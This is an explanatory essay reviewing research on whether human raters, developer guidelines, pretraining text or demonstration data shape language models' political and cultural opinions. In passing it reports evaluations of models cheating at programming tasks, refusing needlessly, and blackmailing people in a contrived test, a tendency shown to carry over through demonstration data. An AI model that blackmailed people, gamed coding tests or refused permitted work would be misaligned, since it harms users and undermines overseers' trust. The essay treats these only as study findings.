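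None of the raters who replied was 65 or older, and OpenAI's tuned models represented older Americans badly, so age looks like a second match between raters and models. But the absence of older raters can't fully explain this, because every other model also represented older Americans badly, including base models that had no raters.

The raters' nationalities make it harder to believe that their opinions transferred directly to the models. Only about three of those who replied were American. Most Filipinos are Catholic and most Bangladeshis are Muslim, but the tuned models moved away from the Catholics and Protestants whom the base models resembled, and were not especially close to American Muslims. Based on nationality alone, one would expect fairly conservative answers about religion and sex, and perhaps no firm opinion of Joe Biden. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did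 align with conservatives, but this is weak evidence because OpinionQA has only 12 questions on the topic.

Nationality may be a poor guide to these raters' views. Freelancers with degrees who work in English for an American company are not typical of Bangladesh or the Philippines, and OpenAI had screened them for agreement with its own researchers. They may have held much the same views as educated Americans. They may also have guessed what an American client wanted and rated accordingly, in which case the model learned the raters' idea of OpenAI's opinions. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

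Santurkar and colleagues are more careful in a footnote than in their main text. They write that they cannot conclude that their method recovers the distribution of OpenAI's raters, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data and raters behind its commercial models. The 19 people in the survey worked on the models in the research paper, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they shaped the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

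### Which of the models used reinforcement learning

Santurkar and colleagues sometimes describe the models that shifted as RLHF-trained, but OpenAI's documentation supports this for only one of the large models, text-davinci-003.

A footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that the InstructGPT models offered to customers used the same human feedback data as those in the company's paper but a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later gave the details in an index of its models, which LessWrong readers discussed under the post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. *How Much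 Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from Scale AI, one of the vendors that supplied OpenAI's raters, gives the same account. The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-001, also had only supervised training.

A model could therefore reach liberal opinions without a reward model. The raters could still be the source, since they wrote the demonstrations and gave the scores of seven, but the shift isn't evidence that RLHF has a special effect.

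Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, said that the outputs that earned a 7 came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied its effects. The study also used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002. The difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from tuning, different pretraining, or both.

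The near-certainty does seem peculiar to text-davinci-003. Perhaps supervised training introduced the leaning and reinforcement learning then exaggerated it, which would fit the arithmetic above. This is only a guess, because the comparison includes just one model of each kind.

### The shift towards Western opinions

A test is fairer when the makeup of the rater pool is known, and Anthropic's pool comes closer to meeting that condition. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied an Anthropic model whose human raters were mainly North Americans, with demographics that roughly matched the US census. They built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions in two international surveys and compared the model's answers with each country's average answers. Their score, unlike the one for OpinionQA,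 ignores the order of the options.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The rater view predicts this, but the pretraining text was also mostly English, and Durmus and colleagues name both the raters and the text as likely causes. The result is awkward for the guidelines view too. Anthropic had also trained the model on a small constitution that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still sounded Western, even when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

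Durmus and colleagues also checked whether the amount of RLHF changed whose opinions the model resembled, and were surprised to find no strong effect. If American raters were moving the model towards American opinions, more of their feedback should have moved it further. The researchers give this result in a footnote, without figures, so it remains possible that the effect came early and then levelled off. Still, it is the study's most direct evidence on the role of raters, and it counts against the view that their opinions decide the model's.

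The model also did not answer like a cross-section of Americans. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. Preference optimization could have turned a majority into near-unanimity. That explanation works less well for a question about sex between unmarried adults. About 31 percent of Americans called it morally unacceptable and the model almost never did, but its most likely answer, at 67 percent, was "Depends on the situation", which seems more like a policy of caution than a public's majority opinion.

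Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after tuning, which Durmus and colleagues had not done. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries, and subtracted each model's agreement with another country from its agreement with the United States. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 2 in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model agreed more with Americans than with the other country.

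| US compared with | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other three chat models in the study, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, moved in the same direction. All the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and the reverse was true afterwards. Agreement with Germany and Australia hardly changed relative to agreement with the United States, so the shift appears to be towards a group of mostly Western countries rather than towards America in particular.

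Only Llama 2 Chat, however, learned its preferences from human raters. The developers of the other three used judgments by GPT-4, so much the same shift happened without any person comparing the answers. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, so its judgments may partly reflect the opinions of OpenAI's raters, but only indirectly and mixed with everything else that shaped GPT-4. Meta did not release the SFT-only version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell whether demonstrations or preference data caused that model's shift.

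### Whose opinions reward models favour

If raters' opinions enter through preference data, they should be easiest to find in the reward model, which learns from that data directly. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling on 554 questions about countries collected from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, only Morocco ranked above the United States. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, the reward model's ranking correlated with Americans' own ranking at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023, where 1 would mean an identical order.

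These very American preferences came from a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments, so they are little evidence of any particular raters' views. More importantly, the language model trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking of countries. It ranked them much as other models built on the same base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions of this kind did not come up during preference tuning, so the reward model had no chance to correct the answers.

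Even a reward model that had learned all of its raters' politics would pass them on only through training prompts where those politics affected its scores. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that raters *decide* a model's values, because few of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward data called for a value judgment. Opinions could still spread from related prompts, but the Starling result suggests they don't always spread far.

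In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, including Starling's, on questions from OpinionQA. Elle had each model score every answer option, converted the scores into a distribution over the options, and compared it with the answers of the 60 groups. The models' answers best matched those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They poorly matched those of groups at the political extremes and some religious groups. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in OpenAI's tuned models, which lean toward the views of liberal, educated people.

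The seven reward models also tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income, at 0.91, but only 0.42 for education, so the finding about less educated people is one of the less certain ones. Different raters could hardly have produced such similar rankings unless they had much in common. Some of the reward models, including Starling's, had no human raters.

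Elle's results don't justify concluding that reward models in general favour Southerners. Ryan and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for Starling's reward model because they consider such short answers a poor fit for reward models. A reward model that barely distinguishes between "A great deal" and "Not at all" will produce an even spread, which the OpinionQA score treats as similar to a group with divided opinions. That may be why Elle's results resemble those for base models. Either way, they don't support the idea that reward models routinely carry the views of liberal graduates.

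No one seems to have directly repeated the OpinionQA experiment on the chatbots of 2026. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), the closest recent work, compares base and post-trained models using data from the same Pew panel, but it measures how well they simulate the opinions of a given group. A model might do that very well and still lean strongly one way when the prompt mentions no group. A proper repeat would need the base model, the tuned model and a description of the raters, but Ryan and colleagues note that most human preference datasets since InstructGPT have not included such a description.

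### How far survey answers can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice surveys, but users rarely talk to chatbots that way. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much the format matters. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and no neutral option. It places people on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers instructed the models to pick one of the answers in 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models.

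Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one, and the fourth did so once. The researchers read 100 such responses from ten models. In 95 the model emphasised that it couldn't hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

That is close to what OpenAI's guidelines on political topics prescribe. A survey that forces a choice therefore suppresses the behaviour that the guidelines are most likely to have produced, and measures what is left. This is a reasonable way to look for traces of raters' opinions, but it exaggerates how much those opinions matter when someone asks a chatbot whether the country should stop immigration and gets a list of arguments. OpinionQA has the same limitation. The tuned models refused only 1 or 2 percent of the time in its format, although developers had encouraged them not to take sides.

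Small changes in wording also change models' answers. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and a model from the company Mistral. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

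Country comparisons have similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues poorly predicted its closeness on others.

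Given this, a model's exact position on a political map deserves little weight, as does its answer to a single question or a claim that it is slightly closer to Canada than to Germany. Elle's main results are also vulnerable because they rest on a single question format.

The general direction of the political lean is more robust. It persisted across Röttger and colleagues' paraphrases, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way across different tests. The shift in OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal and educated Americans is fairly robust too. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in random order and, on 500 of the questions, with different instructions. The scores changed slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they resembled stayed largely the same. These checks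 make the shift more credible, but they can't strengthen the evidence linking it to InstructGPT's raters.

Ryan and colleagues found that tuning moved all four chat models towards Western opinions. They compared each model with its own base model on the same questions, so some of the effects of format should cancel out, though tuning may also change how a model reacts to a format. The shared direction is unlikely to be an accident of wording, but the size of the movement, a few percentage points, is much less certain.

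## The case that pretraining and demonstration data decide

Tuning moved Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr towards Western opinions although no person had compared their answers. This is hard to explain if a model's values come from its preference data, whether through the raters' opinions or the rules they applied. A third view is that the values form earlier in training. By the time a rater compares two replies about immigration, web text and demonstrations have already shaped the model that wrote them. Both replies may therefore take much the same position, leaving the rater to pick the better-written one.

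Different people write pretraining text and demonstrations, and evidence that one matters is sometimes evidence against the other, so each needs a separate argument.

### The starting point of a reward model

Two reward models trained on the same choices can score answers differently, as the pair that preferred "Love" and "Freedom" did. To see how general the difference is, Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma 2 and the others on the Llama 3 family.

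Their method, exhaustive token search, works because a reward model can score any answer, however odd. The researchers ask a question that calls for a one-word reply, such as the one about the greatest thing ever. The reward model then scores every token in its vocabulary (the fixed list of words and word fragments from which a language model builds text) as if it were the reply. The researchers sort the scores to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, so they don't have to guess what a language model would have written.

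Christian and colleagues turned such rankings into a measure of values by using word lists that psychologists had already sorted. One list separates agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family"). For the ten models, they scored only the listed words, using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

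On the "best thing" questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the "worst thing" questions the pattern reversed. Word likelihood alone would not explain this, because a model that ranked "freedom" high only because the word was likelier would have done so on both sets of questions. The difference was of medium size, with averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). It was also only relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

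These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, which Google and Meta had already trained on demonstrations and preferences. To test whether the split existed before that training, the researchers checked versions of one small Gemma and one small Llama that had only been pretrained. They found the same split in the probabilities the two models assigned to agency and communion words. This check justifies attributing the split to pretraining, but it covers only one pair of models.

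They also compared the instruction-tuned versions directly, by giving each token the score

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that Gemma answers with the token $y$ and $q$ is the probability that Llama does. The difference of logarithms is, up to scale, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through preference optimization. The first factor shrinks the score of tokens that neither model would ever use. If Gemma answered "Love" 60 percent of the time and Llama 20 percent (invented figures), the score would be 0.4 × −1.10, or about −0.44. In the real comparison "Freedom" came first among some 85,500 tokens, and "Love" came last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

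Christian and colleagues tested whether enough preference data would remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. They trained their own reward models from a small version of each, with identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, then narrowed until roughly a third of the way through training, when it stopped narrowing. They then trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More pairs left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

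In two cases, training did not close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others after training on 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the model's values too.

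Commercial developers may well have enough data to overcome some of this. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap considerably, and few of the pairs concerned values.

The result is solid for the one-word answers to very general questions that it measures, but a preference for "freedom" over "love" does not imply a position on immigration. The result does establish that the base model enters the formula for a tuned model twice, as the starting point and again in the reward.

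### Political lean from lessons in fact

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) report a more political result from reward models trained without political preference data. They trained the models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and everyday facts written by other language models. They trained base models of three sizes from the openly documented Pythia family on each dataset, which gave twelve combinations.

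They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Left-leaning statements did well on labour unions, renewable energy and immigration, while right-leaning ones did better on taxes and the death penalty.

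Fulay and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the reward models' left lean. The first was that the factual datasets contained political content. About 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others was political, and the researchers removed those examples before training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. To test this, they trained a very simple model that only counts short sequences of words. It showed the same lean on the dataset of everyday facts but not on the other three, so style may explain the result for that one dataset.

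The remaining possible explanation for the lean is what Pythia learned in pretraining. If web pages that are accurate about science also tend to support climate policy, a model that learns to reward accuracy may also reward support for the policy. Fulay and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for individual topics but do not settle where the lean comes from. One weakness of the study is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. The researchers told it to match length and style, and they read samples, but neither step would reliably catch that difference.

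If the pretraining explanation is right, it also helps explain how OpenAI's guidelines could have moved the model to the left even though they prohibited raters from favouring a political group. The guidelines also told raters to reward truthfulness, which could have shifted the model through associations already in the base model, without any influence from the raters' own politics. The rule and the web text would then be joint causes, and it would make little sense to ask which one determined the shift.

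Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, and all three leaned left. This result is probably more trustworthy than the nearly opposite one from Elle's multiple-choice test, because Fulay's test used whole sentences, which suit a reward model better than bare answer options.

### Left-leaning text at every stage

Ceron and colleagues looked for political lean in the training data. They chose three models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap and had two language models label sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Only OLMo 3 has public data for the later training stages.

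| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 demonstrations | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

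On a test set of news articles, the classifier identified 75 percent of the right-leaning pieces but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. A separate count based on the known leanings of news websites gave results in the same direction for the three corpora where it was possible.

Post-training data contains less political content than pretraining data but is much more one-sided. On its own, this seems to point to demonstrations as the source of the lean. The ratio for the preference data is harder to interpret because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. When both answers lean left to the same degree, the pair provides no training signal about politics.

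Ceron and colleagues then compared what the data supports with what the models support, on eight policy issues such as migration, social welfare, and law and order. For each issue they scored a dataset as

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. If 60 documents supported a restrictive migration policy and 40 opposed it, the stance would be 0.2. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the two sets of stances correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and its main corpus, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO.

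These correlations are high, but they can't establish which stage caused the stances, mainly because the datasets are so alike. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and all six datasets lean the same way on all eight issues. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other corpus, even without having been trained on it. A high correlation with the demonstrations is just as uninformative if the demonstrations mostly repeat the politics of the web.

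Eight issues are also very few data points. The 95 percent confidence interval for OLMo 3's base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the small differences between stages mean little. A correlation also ignores overall strength, so if SFT doubled the strength of every stance, the model's correlation with any dataset would not change. Something like this may have happened, since OLMo 3 took the same sides at every stage but usually more firmly after tuning. But base models are bad at following instructions, so erratic answers may explain part of the difference. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between data and stances as associative, not causal.

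The order of events is better evidence for pretraining than the correlations are. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model before it was trained on the demonstrations. Pretraining would also fit the shift in OpenAI's early models if tuning amplified a faint existing lean. Immigration is the exception, since Pythia's corpus had the highest left-to-right ratio of the four, yet Pythia was the only model with a slight tendency to support restricting migration. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, and its overall correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant.

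Stereotypes seem to emerge at a similar point in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved throughout training and found that the models acquired social biases mostly early in pretraining.

### How quickly demonstrations set a stance

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers have to change one stage and hold the others fixed. Bhatia and colleagues did this for each stage after pretraining. They trained each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of demonstrations. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca of tasks and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote. The people who built these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular values in mind.

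The two datasets nevertheless produced different opinions on immigration. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its replies rose by 38 percentage points after 9 percent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the share supporting immigration rose by 15. The smaller Qwen model also became mostly neutral when trained on WildChat and more supportive when trained on Alpaca.

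The demonstrations themselves had the same profiles. Of the WildChat examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues connect the pattern to the known tendency of machine-written training data to agree with whatever the prompt brings up. It does not make Alpaca left-wing, because the topics included the death penalty and religion as well as immigration.

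Demonstrations therefore determined whether Llama and Qwen took a side at all, overriding whatever the models had learned about this in pretraining. This is strong evidence for the influence of demonstrations and weak evidence against that of pretraining, though the experiment did not vary the pretraining data. Llama and Qwen may also have started with similar political leanings, as did the corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured.

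Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found a similar result in much larger models. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas, though none of the tests was about politics. The researchers had not expected this result, and they don't claim it holds for other companies' models.

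The preferences that survive from pretraining may differ in kind from stances. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They put each of 4,442 requests to OLMo 3 thirty times, then rephrased it as thirty everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer after rephrasing, and shallow if it did not.

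The base model had deep preferences on 9.8 percent of the requests, and the finished model had them on 12.6 percent. Shallow preferences grew from 8.0 to 38.9 percent over the same stages. After SFT, the most stable preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the least stable. Preferences about subjects such as butterflies may not behave like political opinions. If they do, the part of a model's political lean that persists across wordings would come mostly from pretraining, and the answers that flip when a prompt says "view" instead of "thoughts" would come mostly from later training.

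### Why ordinary preference data changes less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They concluded that preference optimization caused "minimal to no" change in values.

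Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less tidy than that. The table shows the change in the share of replies that support each topic.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A change of 0.27 means that 27 more replies in every hundred supported action on climate change, which most users would notice. SimPO had a larger effect on immigration than SFT on Alpaca did. The algorithms also produced different results on immigration from the same preferences. With DPO, the share of replies opposing it rose by 0.10, while the share supporting it hardly moved. These effects are smaller than those of SFT on WildChat, but "minimal" understates them.

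The researchers' explanation for the small effects is still convincing. They estimated the stances of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair and called the distance between them the value gap. In both datasets, the gap was close to zero for most pairs. The chosen answer was longer, friendlier or better organised, but it took the same position as the rejected one. Raters can't express a view on immigration by choosing between two replies that agree about it. In a company's own pipeline, both replies usually come from the same model, so the gap is probably small there too.

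To test a wide gap between paired answers, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained models to prefer the supporting answers, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. DPO now shifted the smaller Llama model's stances considerably. Training on the original labels raised its support for immigration by 0.53, and training on the reversed labels raised its opposition by 0.46. On abortion the changes were 0.84 and 0.90, close to a complete shift.

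PPO hardly changed the same model's support for immigration in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. But in their appendix, a Llama model that had been trained on Alpaca instead of WildChat moved 0.37 towards opposing immigration under PPO. That figure may be wrong, because the appendix prints identical shifts in a second table for another model, so one of the tables is presumably a mistake.

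The pairs that developers show raters therefore largely limit the raters' influence. This weakens the rater view as an account of ordinary datasets. Developers can give raters more influence by having them compare answers that disagree.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a case where preference data seems to have had an effect that demonstrations did not. In the test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether the model must do a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message breaks off just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but many tuned models give a higher probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task.

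OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed almost no such lean as a base model or after SFT, then acquired it abruptly at the DPO stage. The Think version of OLMo 3, trained for long reasoning, went through the same sequence of stages but never acquired the lean. The Think version's preference pairs contrasted good reasoning with poor reasoning, while the Instruct version's compared chat replies. This fits the value-gap explanation well, since chat replies can differ in how they treat harmful requests and reasoning traces mostly don't. The test is indirect, though, because SFT may have changed how the model handles harmful requests without changing what it predicts about a coin.

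### Base models that take no side

Bladon and Bent (2026) challenge the pretraining half of the case most directly, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers on invented international incidents. In one, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft after it enters its airspace. They asked each model which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and kept only scenarios where the two questions generally produced consistent answers.

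The main measure is how much a model favours China, in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is indistinguishable from neutral, although Alibaba had pretrained it largely on Chinese text. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After tuning, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi.

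The Qwen result is hard to explain away, because the same test on the same family showed no lean before tuning and a strong pro-China lean after it. The broader pattern is weaker evidence, since six or more matches out of seven, or six or more mismatches, would occur one time in eight if the direction of each shift were random. Qwen is also the only Chinese chat model that ended up clearly pro-China. The base versions were not very neutral either. Among the six that Bladon and Bent count as neutral, the lowest score corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Another complication is that one of those six, Mistral's, almost never answered with either option, so its score is barely informative.

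A base model may also have leanings that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. Tuning would then reveal a lean that was already there. This could reconcile their result with that of Ceron and colleagues, who found faint political stances in base models by asking each question in many ways. Or the results may differ because the web has a general slant on welfare and the environment but no consistent slant on who was right in a border skirmish.

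The paper's title overstates its evidence. "Post-training" covers everything between the base and chat versions, including SFT, preference optimization and any guidelines that governed them. Alibaba's demonstrations could have produced the entire shift, and a model could have written them.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

If another chatbot wrote the demonstrations, we still have to ask what decided that chatbot's values. In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues used as training data, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced answers. The researchers trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had written rules against its chatbot taking sides. A university team that trains Llama on WildChat therefore gets a model that declines to discuss immigration policy, even though the team wrote no such rule and hired no raters.

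Alpaca's answers came instead from text-davinci-003, the model that put nearly all its probability on the typical opinions of liberal and moderate Americans. Models trained on Alpaca could pick up some of those opinions even if their developers never dealt with OpenAI's raters. An experiment on these models can't show whether the opinions originally came from OpenAI's raters or its guidelines, because Alpaca contains only the finished text.

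The clearest test of how much the source of the demonstrations matters comes from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, changing only which models wrote the answers. The original answers came from the Chinese reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

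Gemini has an odd habit called date confusion, in which it expresses doubt that the year is 2026. Flash kept the habit when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and lost it when it was trained on OLMo's original answers. The same was true of a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario. But how much distress Flash expressed when a user kept telling it that it was wrong depended on the choice of prompts, and hardly at all on who had answered them.

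OLMo 3 comes from an American research institute, but Chinese companies' models wrote at least some of the original answers in its demonstrations. That might be relevant to the 6.28 to 1 ratio that Ceron and colleagues found, although they measured the demonstrations for the Instruct version, which may have had other authors.

A developer can't easily delete an inherited trait it dislikes. About 7 percent of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. The date confusion remained when Google DeepMind's researchers dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, but it went away when they kept the prompts and used OLMo's original answers for them. If political stances behave like date confusion, removing every demonstration about immigration would leave a model's view of immigration largely intact, and the developer would do better to get answers to the same questions from another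 source.

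## How much guidelines leave to a rater's judgment

A developer's guidelines make the rater pool irrelevant only where they determine which of two answers is better. The case for guidelines and the case for raters' opinions therefore differ first on what share of comparisons the guidelines leave to the rater's discretion.

### Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters long instructions, but Anthropic left much more to its raters' judgment when it trained an early assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that they did not set out to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret both words "as they see fit". The researchers wanted to test a training method, and they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions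 that are hard to write down.

The crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic treated the other reply as the better one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

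Anthropic also chose its workers differently from OpenAI. It looked for people who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not test whether they agreed with its researchers. When it made this selection, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. When the researchers later checked a sample of 320 comparisons, their choices matched the workers' only about 63 percent of the time. With chance agreement at 50 percent, that is a kappa of about 0.26, compared with roughly 0.45 among InstructGPT's raters.

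This dataset came from loose instructions and a handful of prolific workers, so one person's quirks could survive into a reward model. That should make it a good place to look for evidence that raters' opinions decide a model's values. Still, Anthropic gave the workers some guidance. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", and its researchers discussed difficult cases with a core group over Slack, a workplace chat service.

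The trained model answered political questions unevenly. When asked whether Democrats or Republicans are better, it replied that it had no political stance, but when asked for its opinion of plastic straws, it called them unnecessary and environmentally harmful and recommended replacing them. (Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers to each question and published the one with the middle score.) Raters who had to decide for themselves what counts as a controversial topic might well produce this pattern. But it could equally come from the starting model, which Anthropic had already trained to behave as if prompted with sample dialogues from a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

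### Words that mean different things to different raters

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment" has no fixed meaning. They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term everyone can support because each group gives it its own meaning. People can agree that a model should be aligned with human values without agreeing on which values, but a developer who collects preference data has to either specify them or leave the choice to the raters.

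Kirk and colleagues split the question of how much to leave to raters into two decisions. The developer first chooses which qualities raters should judge, either by asking a broad question such as "Which output is better?" or by naming specific qualities such as honesty. The second decision is whether to define those qualities or let the raters define them, which Kirk and colleagues describe using Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness but left the definitions to its workers, whereas OpenAI's rules on political topics defined in detail the behaviour it wanted.

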